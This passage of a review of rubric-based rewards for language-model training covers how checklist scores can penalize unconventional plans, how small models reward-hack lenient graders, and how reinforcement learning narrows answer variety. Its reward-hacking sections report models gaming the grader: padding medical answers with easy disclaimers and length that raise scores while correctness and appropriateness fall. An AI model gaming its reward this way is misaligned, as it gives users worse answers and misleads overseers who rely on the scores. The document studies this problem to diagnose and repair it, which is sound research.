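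The fourth step is therefore too simple. A model can benefit from this training without memorizing one route for each problem, and it meets new problems for which it has no route to repeat. It may still learn to prefer the kinds of approach that get published. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favor proposals that resemble well-known work over original ones.

These experiments measured novelty after training, but none of the three studies had experts pick out sound but unusual plans and compare their scores with those of equally sound plans that followed the paper. The penalty in the second and third steps is therefore inferred from how the lists are made. Salimi and colleagues' reward does require a correct grader to withhold credit from a different idea, but nobody measured how many good ideas were denied credit this way.

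### Scoring ideas without a list

Another option is to learn an overall score from people's preferences, which removes the known solution altogether. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, trained a model on 19,670 pairs of research ideas, one better than the other. Some pairs came from peer reviews, some from citation counts and some from automatic comparisons. If the model gives two ideas the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is better is

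P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The better of the model's two versions picked the idea with stronger reviews in 67.8% of pairs and the idea with more citations in 72.4%. The best of 23 other evaluators did so in 62.8% and 60.6%. The model has a clear lead but still gets about three in ten pairs wrong. The comparison left out lists of criteria drawn from papers, so it doesn't show whether an overall score beats Goel and colleagues' approach.

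A learned score does not guarantee fair treatment for new approaches either. A model that imitates reviewers and citing authors might recover some of what written criteria miss in peer review, but it could also learn their prejudices and undervalue an idea that is ahead of its time.

Xin and colleagues also ran what they call a novelty attack, giving four evaluators other than their own model 50 ideas from published papers to see whether they would recognize the ideas as old. The evaluators wrongly rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. The worst evaluator gave every idea high marks for novelty, even though it had found the source paper for 80% of them.

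This test concerns old ideas that pass as new, so it can't show whether evaluators reject new ideas that are sound. But it weakens the evidence from *PaperGym*, where only models judged novelty. A plan may have won those comparisons by combining familiar methods in a way that only looked original.

### Four ways to repair a list

A developer who wants to keep the list can rewrite the criteria that demand the known method. The task about tool documentation shows what each repair would achieve. Suppose, to simplify, that seven of ten points go to requirements that every plan below meets. The other three go to a plan that decides when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions. The conventional plan does this and scores 1.0. Three other plans are equally sound:

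- The test-set plan stops when success on separate test tasks levels off.
- The agreement plan stops when several different language models, reading the same documentation, all use the tool in the same way.
- The one-pass plan writes the documentation once, after a large batch of trials, and starts afresh whenever a tool changes. It makes no gradual revisions, so it has no stopping rule.

Suppose also that the list's author thought of the test-set plan but not of the agreement plan.

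| Version of the list | Test-set plan | Agreement plan | One-pass plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Credit for either of two listed stopping rules | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Branches, with an exemption for plans without revisions | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Result: revisions stop before they do harm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Credit for any equivalent step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Giving credit for any one of several criteria is the simplest repair, but it helps only the alternatives that somebody has listed.

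Branches can do more, because choosing one method may make other requirements irrelevant. *ReasModel* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses them to grade reports on 46 problems from a Chinese mathematical modeling contest. A model drafted 282 requirements from the contest's official evaluation criteria, and people revised them to preserve valid alternatives. A report that correctly follows one accepted path loses no points for leaving out another. The score is a weighted average, as in ordinary summed scoring, but it counts only the requirements that apply to the report and allows partial credit. In the example, the one-pass plan earns all 7 points that apply to it and scores 1.0. The agreement plan still scores 0.7, because it does make revisions and its stopping rule is not on any branch. Branches also create a risk in training, since a model could learn to choose whichever branch has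 the fewest requirements.

A criterion about results covers methods that nobody foresaw. But a plan has no results yet, so the grader has to predict them, for example whether agreement among models would stop the revisions in time. A literal grader may still fail a plan with only one pass because it has no revisions to stop.

In mathematics, a marker can accept a different intermediate result if it serves the same purpose in the proof, and can usually use logic to check whether it does. In a research plan, equivalence between steps is a matter of opinion, and the one-pass plan has no step to compare.

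The two repairs that rescue the agreement plan do so by giving the grader more discretion. They will work only as well as the grader can judge an unfamiliar method, and a list was supposed to make that ability less important.

None of the four repairs can put an unexpected plan ahead of the conventional one. Even if the one-pass plan cost a tenth as much to run, it would at best tie at 1.0. Ren and colleagues do reward novelty separately, within a general mark for modeling quality. Novelty and contribution count for 10% of that mark, which counts for 35% of the total, so they are worth 3.5 points out of 100, compared with 15 for the report's visual quality.

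### Criteria learned from readers' preferences

A developer can learn which criteria agree with readers' choices instead of deriving criteria from one solution. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* does this for long research reports. It uses the experts' pairwise choices described earlier to train a model that writes a weighted list of criteria for each new question.

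In training, the model writes several lists of criteria for a question whose two reports the experts have already compared. A grader rates both reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion and calculates their weighted averages. A list earns +1 if the report the experts preferred has the higher average and −1 otherwise. The model also gets credit when another model rates the list as coherent and complete, and it loses a point if the list has the wrong format.

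In the bakery example, this method would penalize the original list if experts preferred the advice not to open a second shop. A list that gave heavy weight to whether to open at all would earn +1. After many similar cases, the model might include such a criterion for a new owner. This is an advantage over copying criteria from one good plan, because the model can learn that advisers should sometimes question the request.

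The model that writes the criteria can learn to reward reports that question the request only if it happens to write such a criterion during training and the experts have seen reports of that kind. The reports in the collection came from a few language models using the same general procedure, and only the two best for each question reached the experts. The experts considered usefulness, coherence, completeness and how well the report met the need behind the question. An unusual report could win on those grounds, but the instructions gave no extra credit for originality.

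The learned lists predicted which report the experts preferred more accurately than generic lists or lists from a model without this training did. Training research systems on scores from the learned lists also improved their results on a benchmark. That benchmark measures comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well a report follows instructions, so a system could score higher without becoming more likely to take an unexpected approach.

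## What a model learns when the list is its reward

A grading flaw that does little harm in a test can do much more in training. A test grades each answer once, so a grader that gives a few undeserved points changes the average only slightly. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so if one of them gained points through a flaw, the next round will contain more answers like it.

Suppose fifteen of sixteen answers to the bakery owner score 0.50, and the other scores 0.60 because it mentions a bank and the grader wrongly accepts this as a financing plan. The error raises the average score by less than 0.01. But GRPO, the training procedure described earlier, divides each answer's lead over the group average by the group's spread, which gives this answer an adjusted value of +3.87. It would get the same value if it had scored 0.51, because the spread would shrink in proportion. Over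 thousands of questions, even a small grading flaw can change how the model writes.

Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it should measure does not. A model can do this without intending to, and in these experiments it never sees the list during training.

### Grader error under training

A model can score higher while its answers get worse, either because the grader gives credit the criteria don't justify or because the criteria leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to tell these causes apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The criteria came from RubricHub, a collection of lists written by language models. The grader in some runs was GPT-4o-mini,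 which is cheap and makes many mistakes. Other runs used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria.

To isolate grader error, the panel applied the same lists to the same answers. The error measure, calculated every 25 training steps, was the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the new credit was mistaken by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

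The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, so they did not reveal the problem. On HealthBench, the medical test with criteria from physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the better grader reached 0.316. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to train larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose by about as much.

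In the 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it had to state, or covered the right topic without making the required point. These three kinds of error were about equally common. Their proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other. Training evidently produced more answers that exposed weaknesses the graders already had.

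In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it full credit.

To measure how often graders credit answers that lack the required content, researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit, had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, and graded them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some answers, which would inflate both figures. Even so, such a grader gives a model in training little extra reward for including that content.

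In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the grader scores each criterion separately on whether the answer meets the requirement, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. Together with several other changes, this raised accuracy on a test of medical research questions by 6 to 20 points over ordinary training.

The choice of grader can matter a great deal even when training goes well. Liu and colleagues tried five graders, and training raised the HealthBench score from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the grader.

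### Higher list scores and worse answers

A better grader still cannot credit or penalize what the list leaves out. To measure the effect of these omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. The three leading models on the panel judged pairs of answers to 500 questions, once with the list and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the list, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

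Their ratings without the list show what changed.

| Rating out of 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more ground, but its answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

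The judges without the list still had some guidance on what mattered. Their instructions named the first five qualities in the table and required them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model. The experiment therefore compared a detailed list for each question with a short general standard.

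Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found an even larger reversal with the same small model and medical collection. After ordinary training on summed criteria, the model won 3.1% of comparisons with its untrained version. GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons using the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues.

In the same study, a model from one of the other training schemes won 20.7% of comparisons under those instructions and 88.6% under instructions from a different study. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the model from ordinary training did under the alternative instructions, so its 3.1% may reflect the judge's standard as much as the answers.

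The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench. Without the list, the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions where it reached a majority verdict both with and without the list. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

### Why faults are harder to list than merits

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical lists. Criteria that reward an answer for having something, such as a fact, a warning or a clear layout, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% depended on the answer avoiding something, such as an error or an invented claim.

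During training, the rate at which answers met the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, which may help explain the weaker reversal there. But both results are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on a more balanced list and ran each version of the training only once.

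List authors have good reason to concentrate on merits. Someone who writes criteria for the bakery owner can name the few things a plan should contain, such as a cost projection. But they have to write the list before seeing the plan, so they can't know which faults will deserve a criterion. The projection alone can be wrong in many ways. It may understate the rent, omit the second baker's wages or assume that every customer of the first shop will also visit the second. Other faults come from quantity, as when ten warnings are each reasonable but together hide the one that matters.

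A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers errors that nobody foresaw. But to apply it, the grader has to check every sentence against its own knowledge, which is much harder than checking whether a plan includes a cost projection. And if the grader can only answer yes or no, a plan with twenty errors loses no more points than a plan with one.

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, take the opposite view. They argue that when a task has many good answers, the possible errors are fewer and more orderly than the possible successes, so a grader should count what is wrong. Their task was to edit a photograph so that the person wears a different garment. The fabric can fall in many acceptable ways, but the sleeves should not change length and the face should not change at all.

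On one test, a model trained on scores for such errors had a weighted error count of 5.31 per image, compared with 5.60 after training on lists of criteria and 6.02 before either kind of training. Training on error scores helped only when the grader counted the errors without writing them out and reported a score. When the grader had to write out each error, it gave nearly identical images very different counts, and training brought no improvement (6.03).

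Both positions can be right, because a few kinds of error can take many forms. The grader in this experiment could also compare each result with the original photograph and a picture of the garment, whereas a story or a business strategy has no such original to check against.

Listing typical faults can help when people already know what they are. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), criteria aimed at reasoning errors reduced "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to the right answer without justification, from 175 to 50. One milder kind of flaw increased from 67 to 118.

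However, counting errors would not reward merits that aren't on the list. A dull story without mistakes would get the highest possible mark, and a superb one could at best tie with it.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes it mainly to how the marks are combined. In the main experiment, another small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions with summed scoring. It then received two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is its score on each question's detailed criteria. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

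Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers repeated the training, saving the model at intervals, and found that much of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 steps. Appropriateness also fell in a version with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test question is "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

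Such an answer can do well under summed scoring because meeting criterion i adds its share of the total weight, wᵢ / Σ wᵢ, to the score, whatever else the answer contains. An answer that misses a criterion of weight 10 can recover the loss by meeting any others whose weights add up to 10. This compensation follows from addition alone, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

One list from the study has 32 criteria, worth 233 points in total, for grading answers to a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Listing the warning signs that need urgent care is worth 10 points. Repeating the person's statement that the pain followed an accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash is worth 7. An answer that mentions the accident and describes whiplash but omits the warning signs earns 15 points, more than an answer that lists only the warning signs.

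In training, what matters is the expected reward. If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, then

expected R = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Raising any pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1 × wᵢ / Σ wᵢ to the reward, however hard the improvement is. Deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance may take clinical reasoning that a small model lacks, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If the two carry equal weight, the reminder is the quicker way to raise the reward. The study acknowledges that this describes what the reward encourages and does not prove what training will do.

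Under compensation, the model still has a reason to include the important advice, since that advice earns its own points. The harm comes from the extra material around it, which can also earn points, because no criterion deducts any when that material hides the decision.

Before training the model, the researchers checked these incentives by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in reward, in hundredths, under summed scoring and under two grouped versions of the list.

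| Edit | Summed | Grouped, original wording | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a listed item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing an answer should not change its score, so differences of about one point are probably noise. Under summed scoring, naming an item clearly raises the score, while deleting the key advice barely lowers it.

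But the small penalty for deletion is weak evidence against addition, because the penalty is just as small when the same criteria are grouped. The untrained model met few of the criteria, so its answers had little credit to lose. Graders may also keep giving credit for content that has been deleted, as Fan and Yoon found.

### Groups that must hold together

The study's fix is to sort the criteria on each list into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. The list for the car accident becomes four groups, which cover the emergency (59 points), the possible causes (118), the examinations to expect (36) and the clarity of the answer (20). If the warning signs belong to the emergency group, an answer that omits them loses 59 points instead of 10.

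Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. If we assume for simplicity that the model meets each criterion independently, raising pᵢ, the probability of meeting criterion i, increases the expected reward in proportion to the group's weight multiplied by the probability that the answer meets all the other criteria in the group. In a group of four where the other three each have a probability of 0.5, that product is one-eighth of the group's weight. If the other three are certain, it is the full weight. The model therefore gains much more reward from meeting the last missing criterion in a group than from meeting an easy one in isolation.

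Each group also ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as not urgent.

In practice, the grader reads a paragraph describing the whole group and answers yes or no, without multiplying anything. The repair therefore replaces about thirty narrow checks with a few broader judgments. That may be why a single overall mark, given with the list in view, did about as well in this experiment, with an appropriateness of 36.7.

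| How the medical model trained | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Summed scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Summed, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Summed, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Summed, with one general criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
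| The same, with the general criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the fall. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either. The failure clauses were worth 2.3 points, less than the typical variation between training runs of the full method.

Even the full method left the model 17 points below where it started. The method still adds the groups' scores together, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another. Answers still grew to three times their original length.

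Larger groups of criteria would reduce compensation further but give the model less to learn from. Fan and colleagues point out that yes-or-no counting produces many ties. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a set of answers with equal scores, because none of them differs from the set's average. With all the criteria in a single group, every answer had the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets.

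Other researchers put conditions on the sum instead of grouping the whole list. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, much like Maloo's rule for professional tasks. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), one criterion can depend on another, so an answer earns little for the later steps of a plan if the first step is missing. A strict version of this rule gave slightly less undeserved credit than a probabilistic version, but withheld much more deserved credit.

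### Missing criteria or the way they are added

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to criteria missing from the lists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to adding up the criteria, because the same criteria did less damage when grouped. The second study's figures support both explanations.

Training on the summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of those points. Keeping the sum but adding one general criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2. Combining the full grouping method with the new criterion recovered 17.1 points, or 61% of the loss.

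The new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the researchers do not count it as part of their method. It also carried as much weight as an average group, so on a list with four groups it would make up a fifth of the new total. General criteria can have a much smaller effect. When Ryu and colleagues added two, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct, the trained model's win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. On HealthBench it rose from 7.1% to 18.5%.

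Ryu and colleagues offer a third diagnosis. A list measures recall, the share of the desired content that an answer contains. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the answer that deserves to be there. They divide an answer into sentences and count how many are both necessary and correct. The reward, in its simplest version, is

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reward is low if either precision or recall is low, so an answer can't make up for poor precision by covering more. The trained model won 68.0% of comparisons with its untrained version, and its recall was only slightly lower than after ordinary training (32.5% compared with 35.7%). Its answers were less than half as long. This probably worked because every useless sentence now lowers the reward, while a general criterion can fail only once.

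Grader error may also account for some of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Every model trained on list scores in that study had the same inexpensive grader, Doubao-mini. Of the physicians' criteria that the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected, a model related to the grader, Doubao-lite, accepted 27.5% before training and about 45% after. By Doubao-lite's marks, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, the study didn't train a model with a stronger grader, so it can't separate grader error from the other two causes.

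The dispute is partly about how to classify repairs. A failure clause, for example, changes how points combine, but it also adds a fault for the grader to check that the original list did not mention.

### Where training on a list improves answers

The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are worst for medicine. The study also trained separate models on science questions, general dialogue and writing, and had two model judges compare their answers with the untrained model's. Neither judge saw a list of criteria. The percentages exclude ties and pairs whose verdict depended on the order of the answers. The last column shows the change in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on four general criteria, such as relevance to the user's situation and lack of repetition.

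| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change on general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In writing, the trained model won 292 of 300 comparisons with one judge and 266 with the other. Its score on a creative writing test also rose from 27.9 to 35.0. This is surprising because written criteria explain readers' choices less well in fiction than in most other fields. The researchers do not give a definite reason.

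Perhaps a weak writer has a lot to learn from a list. Criteria about structure, detail and following the prompt can improve a clumsy story even if they don't capture what makes a good story distinctive. The judges looked for usefulness, relevance, suitability and economy, so we can learn little about voice or originality from their verdicts. No fiction editor read the stories. The result is still strong evidence that training on summed criteria does not always make answers worse.

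The two judges reached opposite conclusions about science from the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete and more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The study had no scientist's verdict for comparison, so it can't show which judge was right.

List scores appear to reward real substance as well as empty mentions, even when no criterion asks for it. In a further test, the researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion covered. Under summed scoring, the reward rose by 0.227 in medicine, 0.189 in writing, 0.179 in dialogue and 0.108 in science, much more than it did for naming an item. The material may have happened to satisfy other criteria, or the grader may have been lenient. However, the share of answers that passed a check for repetition and unhelpful content fell by 25 to 38 percentage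 points.

Across seven public tests, summed scoring raised the small model's average from 39.2 to 45.6, and grouping raised it to 46.9. Summed scoring did slightly better than grouping on a test that rewards broad coverage of research literature. A researcher may want an answer that lists every known method, though such an answer may be tiresome in a consultation.

Using list scores only to choose training examples also did no harm to appropriateness. Another version of the model learned by imitating answers that each had the best list score out of six, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3, from 54.1 for the untrained model. Choosing among six finished answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a flawed score than hundreds of rounds of training on that score do.

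*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also reports gains that did not depend on the list. Its model learned to rewrite search queries, and a separate, unchanged model wrote concise answers from the results. Two judges with a reference answer but no list scored these answers slightly higher, and in one test the average rose from 0.743 to 0.755. The model in training could not pad the answers, which may explain why the reversal did not appear.

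Most of these results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. A stronger model would find the difficult criteria easier, so compensation might matter less. It might also be better at finding weaknesses in its grader. Physicians wrote some of the criteria, but models judged all the answers from the trained models. On a set of responses that physicians had also marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but it did worst on complex responses.

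### What the repairs do to an unlisted merit

The repairs above are meant for answers that collect points without being good. They can worsen the opposite problem, where a good answer collects few points, as with the advice not to open a second bakery.

Suppose the bakery criteria form three groups: market analysis with staffing, costs with financing, and risks alone. The conventional plan loses its points for costs because it has no financing, so its score falls from 0.83 to 0.58. The advice not to open also loses its points for costs and keeps only the 2 points for risks, so its score falls from 0.42 to 0.17. That is less than a third of the conventional plan's score, down from half.

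Precision creates a different problem, because the method from Ryu and colleagues counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion on the list. Suppose the advice has ten correct sentences, six about costs and risks and four explaining that the oven is what limits sales. If the grader matches none of those four to a criterion, precision is 0.6 and the reward is 0.49. Deleting the four sentences would raise precision to 1 and the reward to 0.59. This reward would therefore train the model to leave out the discovery about the oven, whereas summed scoring only gave it no credit.

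## Whether checklists make answers alike

If training removes whatever earns no points, a model's answers may also grow more alike. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of answers. One model may give nearly the same answer every time it gets a prompt, different models may give similar answers, and people may start to write alike, with or without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once may not notice, because the answer can be good even if everybody else got the same one.

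### How researchers measure sameness

The most common measure of how alike answers are uses a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-duplicates and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Jiang and colleagues had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word for a social media page about success and wealth.

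These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to different prompts had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers, so they don't show whether fifty people would have given more varied answers.

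Another approach is to count ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 new metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. In a set of the original study's responses, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. One idea dominated and the others were rare, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

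The choice of measure can even reverse the result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a language model before and after its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant. After the training, the stories were more varied in wording, with a score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but less varied in meaning, with a score that fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

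### The argument that lists narrow answers

The case against lists has three premises:

1. Every answer to a prompt faces the same list.
2. Training favors the cheapest way for the model to satisfy that list.
3. Variation that the list ignores disappears.

The first premise is true by design. It can also hold across models, because developers can train on the same public collections of lists, such as RubricHub. The second premise has some support, since safety disclaimers spread quickly through medical answers when they earned easy points.

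The third premise, that checklists make answers alike, is less obvious. Suppose the criteria for a ghost story are a haunted house, a believable family and an ending that explains the haunting, and none concerns voice. One story has an ordinary narrator, and the family's dog narrates another. If both meet every criterion, they get the same reward, so it isn't clear why the reward would make unusual narrators disappear.

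In practice the dog might lose points. A grader may not recognize an explanation given through smells and noises, just as it may fail a research plan that uses an unfamiliar method. But suppose the grader is perceptive and the two scores are equal.

One piece of theory suggests that the dog would survive. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of training with such a penalty:

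π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π*(y) is the probability after training, R(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same reward by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. If the starting model used an ordinary narrator three times as often as a dog narrator, and both kinds of answer earned the same reward, the trained model would too.

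This protection is limited. A weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. With β at 0.02, scoring 0.05 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by e^2.5, or about 12. An answer that was rare to begin with also stays rare. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that when the penalty is weak and good answers earn equal rewards, even the distribution that maximizes the training objective tends to be concentrated on a few answers.

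### How equally good answers drift apart

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes a model's output collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* how this can happen even among answers with identical rewards.

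Their result concerns a simplified learner that adjusts the probability of each answer separately. An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average reward. If p is the probability of an answer, then for any two answers i and j

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its own probability, so a common answer gets a bigger push than a rare one of equal quality.

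Suppose the model uses the ordinary narrator 30% of the time and the dog 10% of the time, and that both stories score 0.8. The other 60% of its stories are weaker and score 0.3. The average reward is 0.5, so both good stories have an advantage of 0.3. But the push is 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the ordinary narrator and only 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the dog. Following the equation forward, and treating the weaker stories as a single answer, gives these shares:

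| Weaker stories | Ordinary narrator | Dog | Ordinary stories per dog story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 34% | 54% | 12% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 |

The dog's share rises a little at first because its story is better than average, but the ordinary narrator then displaces it. If the ratio had stayed at 3 to 1, as in the formula with a penalty, the shares would have ended near 75% and 25%.

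This collapse isn't inevitable in real training, though Sinha and colleagues say it is. The drift occurs only when there are worse answers for the good ones to beat. With only two equally good answers, both advantages are zero and the ratio doesn't change, and in the example the drift slows greatly as the weaker stories disappear. A language model also can't adjust each story separately, because all its stories depend on the same internal settings. A strong enough penalty can hold the ratio where it started, although Sinha and colleagues argue that a penalty merely opposes the pressure toward collapse.

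Their experiments show the drift in practice. In one, a learner moved across a grid toward either of two goals with the same reward. Thirty-five routes led to one goal and seven to the other. The learner found both goals early, but after training with GRPO it went to the one with 35 routes nearly every time. An ordinary narrator may have a similar advantage, because many of the openings a model is likely to write lead to one.

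The rarer an answer becomes, the less chance training has to bring it back, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. If the dog narrates 5% of stories, a sampled group of sixteen has no dog narrator about 44% of the time, and training can't reinforce a story that the model didn't write.

They tested this on problems with several correct answers, such as coloring a network so that no two connected points match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. Variety is then the probability that two correct answers differ:

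variety = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Training one small model with right-or-wrong rewards reduced this figure in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. Afterward it did so for as few as 22.

Narrowing can also spread beyond the rewarded answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training reduced the variety of answers even to questions the model had never answered correctly. A preference for ordinary narrators could likewise carry over from ghost stories to other prompts.

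These results make the third premise plausible, since a right-or-wrong check gives all correct solutions the same score, just as the list gives the same score whichever narrator is used. But they also weaken the case against lists in particular, because variety fell even though none of the rewards in these experiments came from a written list of criteria.

### Story variety after training on lists

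Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, measured variety in stories after training on checklists. They compared an untrained Qwen3-4B model with two versions trained on summed checklist scores, one with ordinary training and the other with their own method, RISE-RL. This method looks for important criteria that the model's answers keep missing and adds as many as five of them to the prompt as hints. It keeps the hinted answers that score above average and trains the model to write such answers without hints. Later in training, the hints stop.

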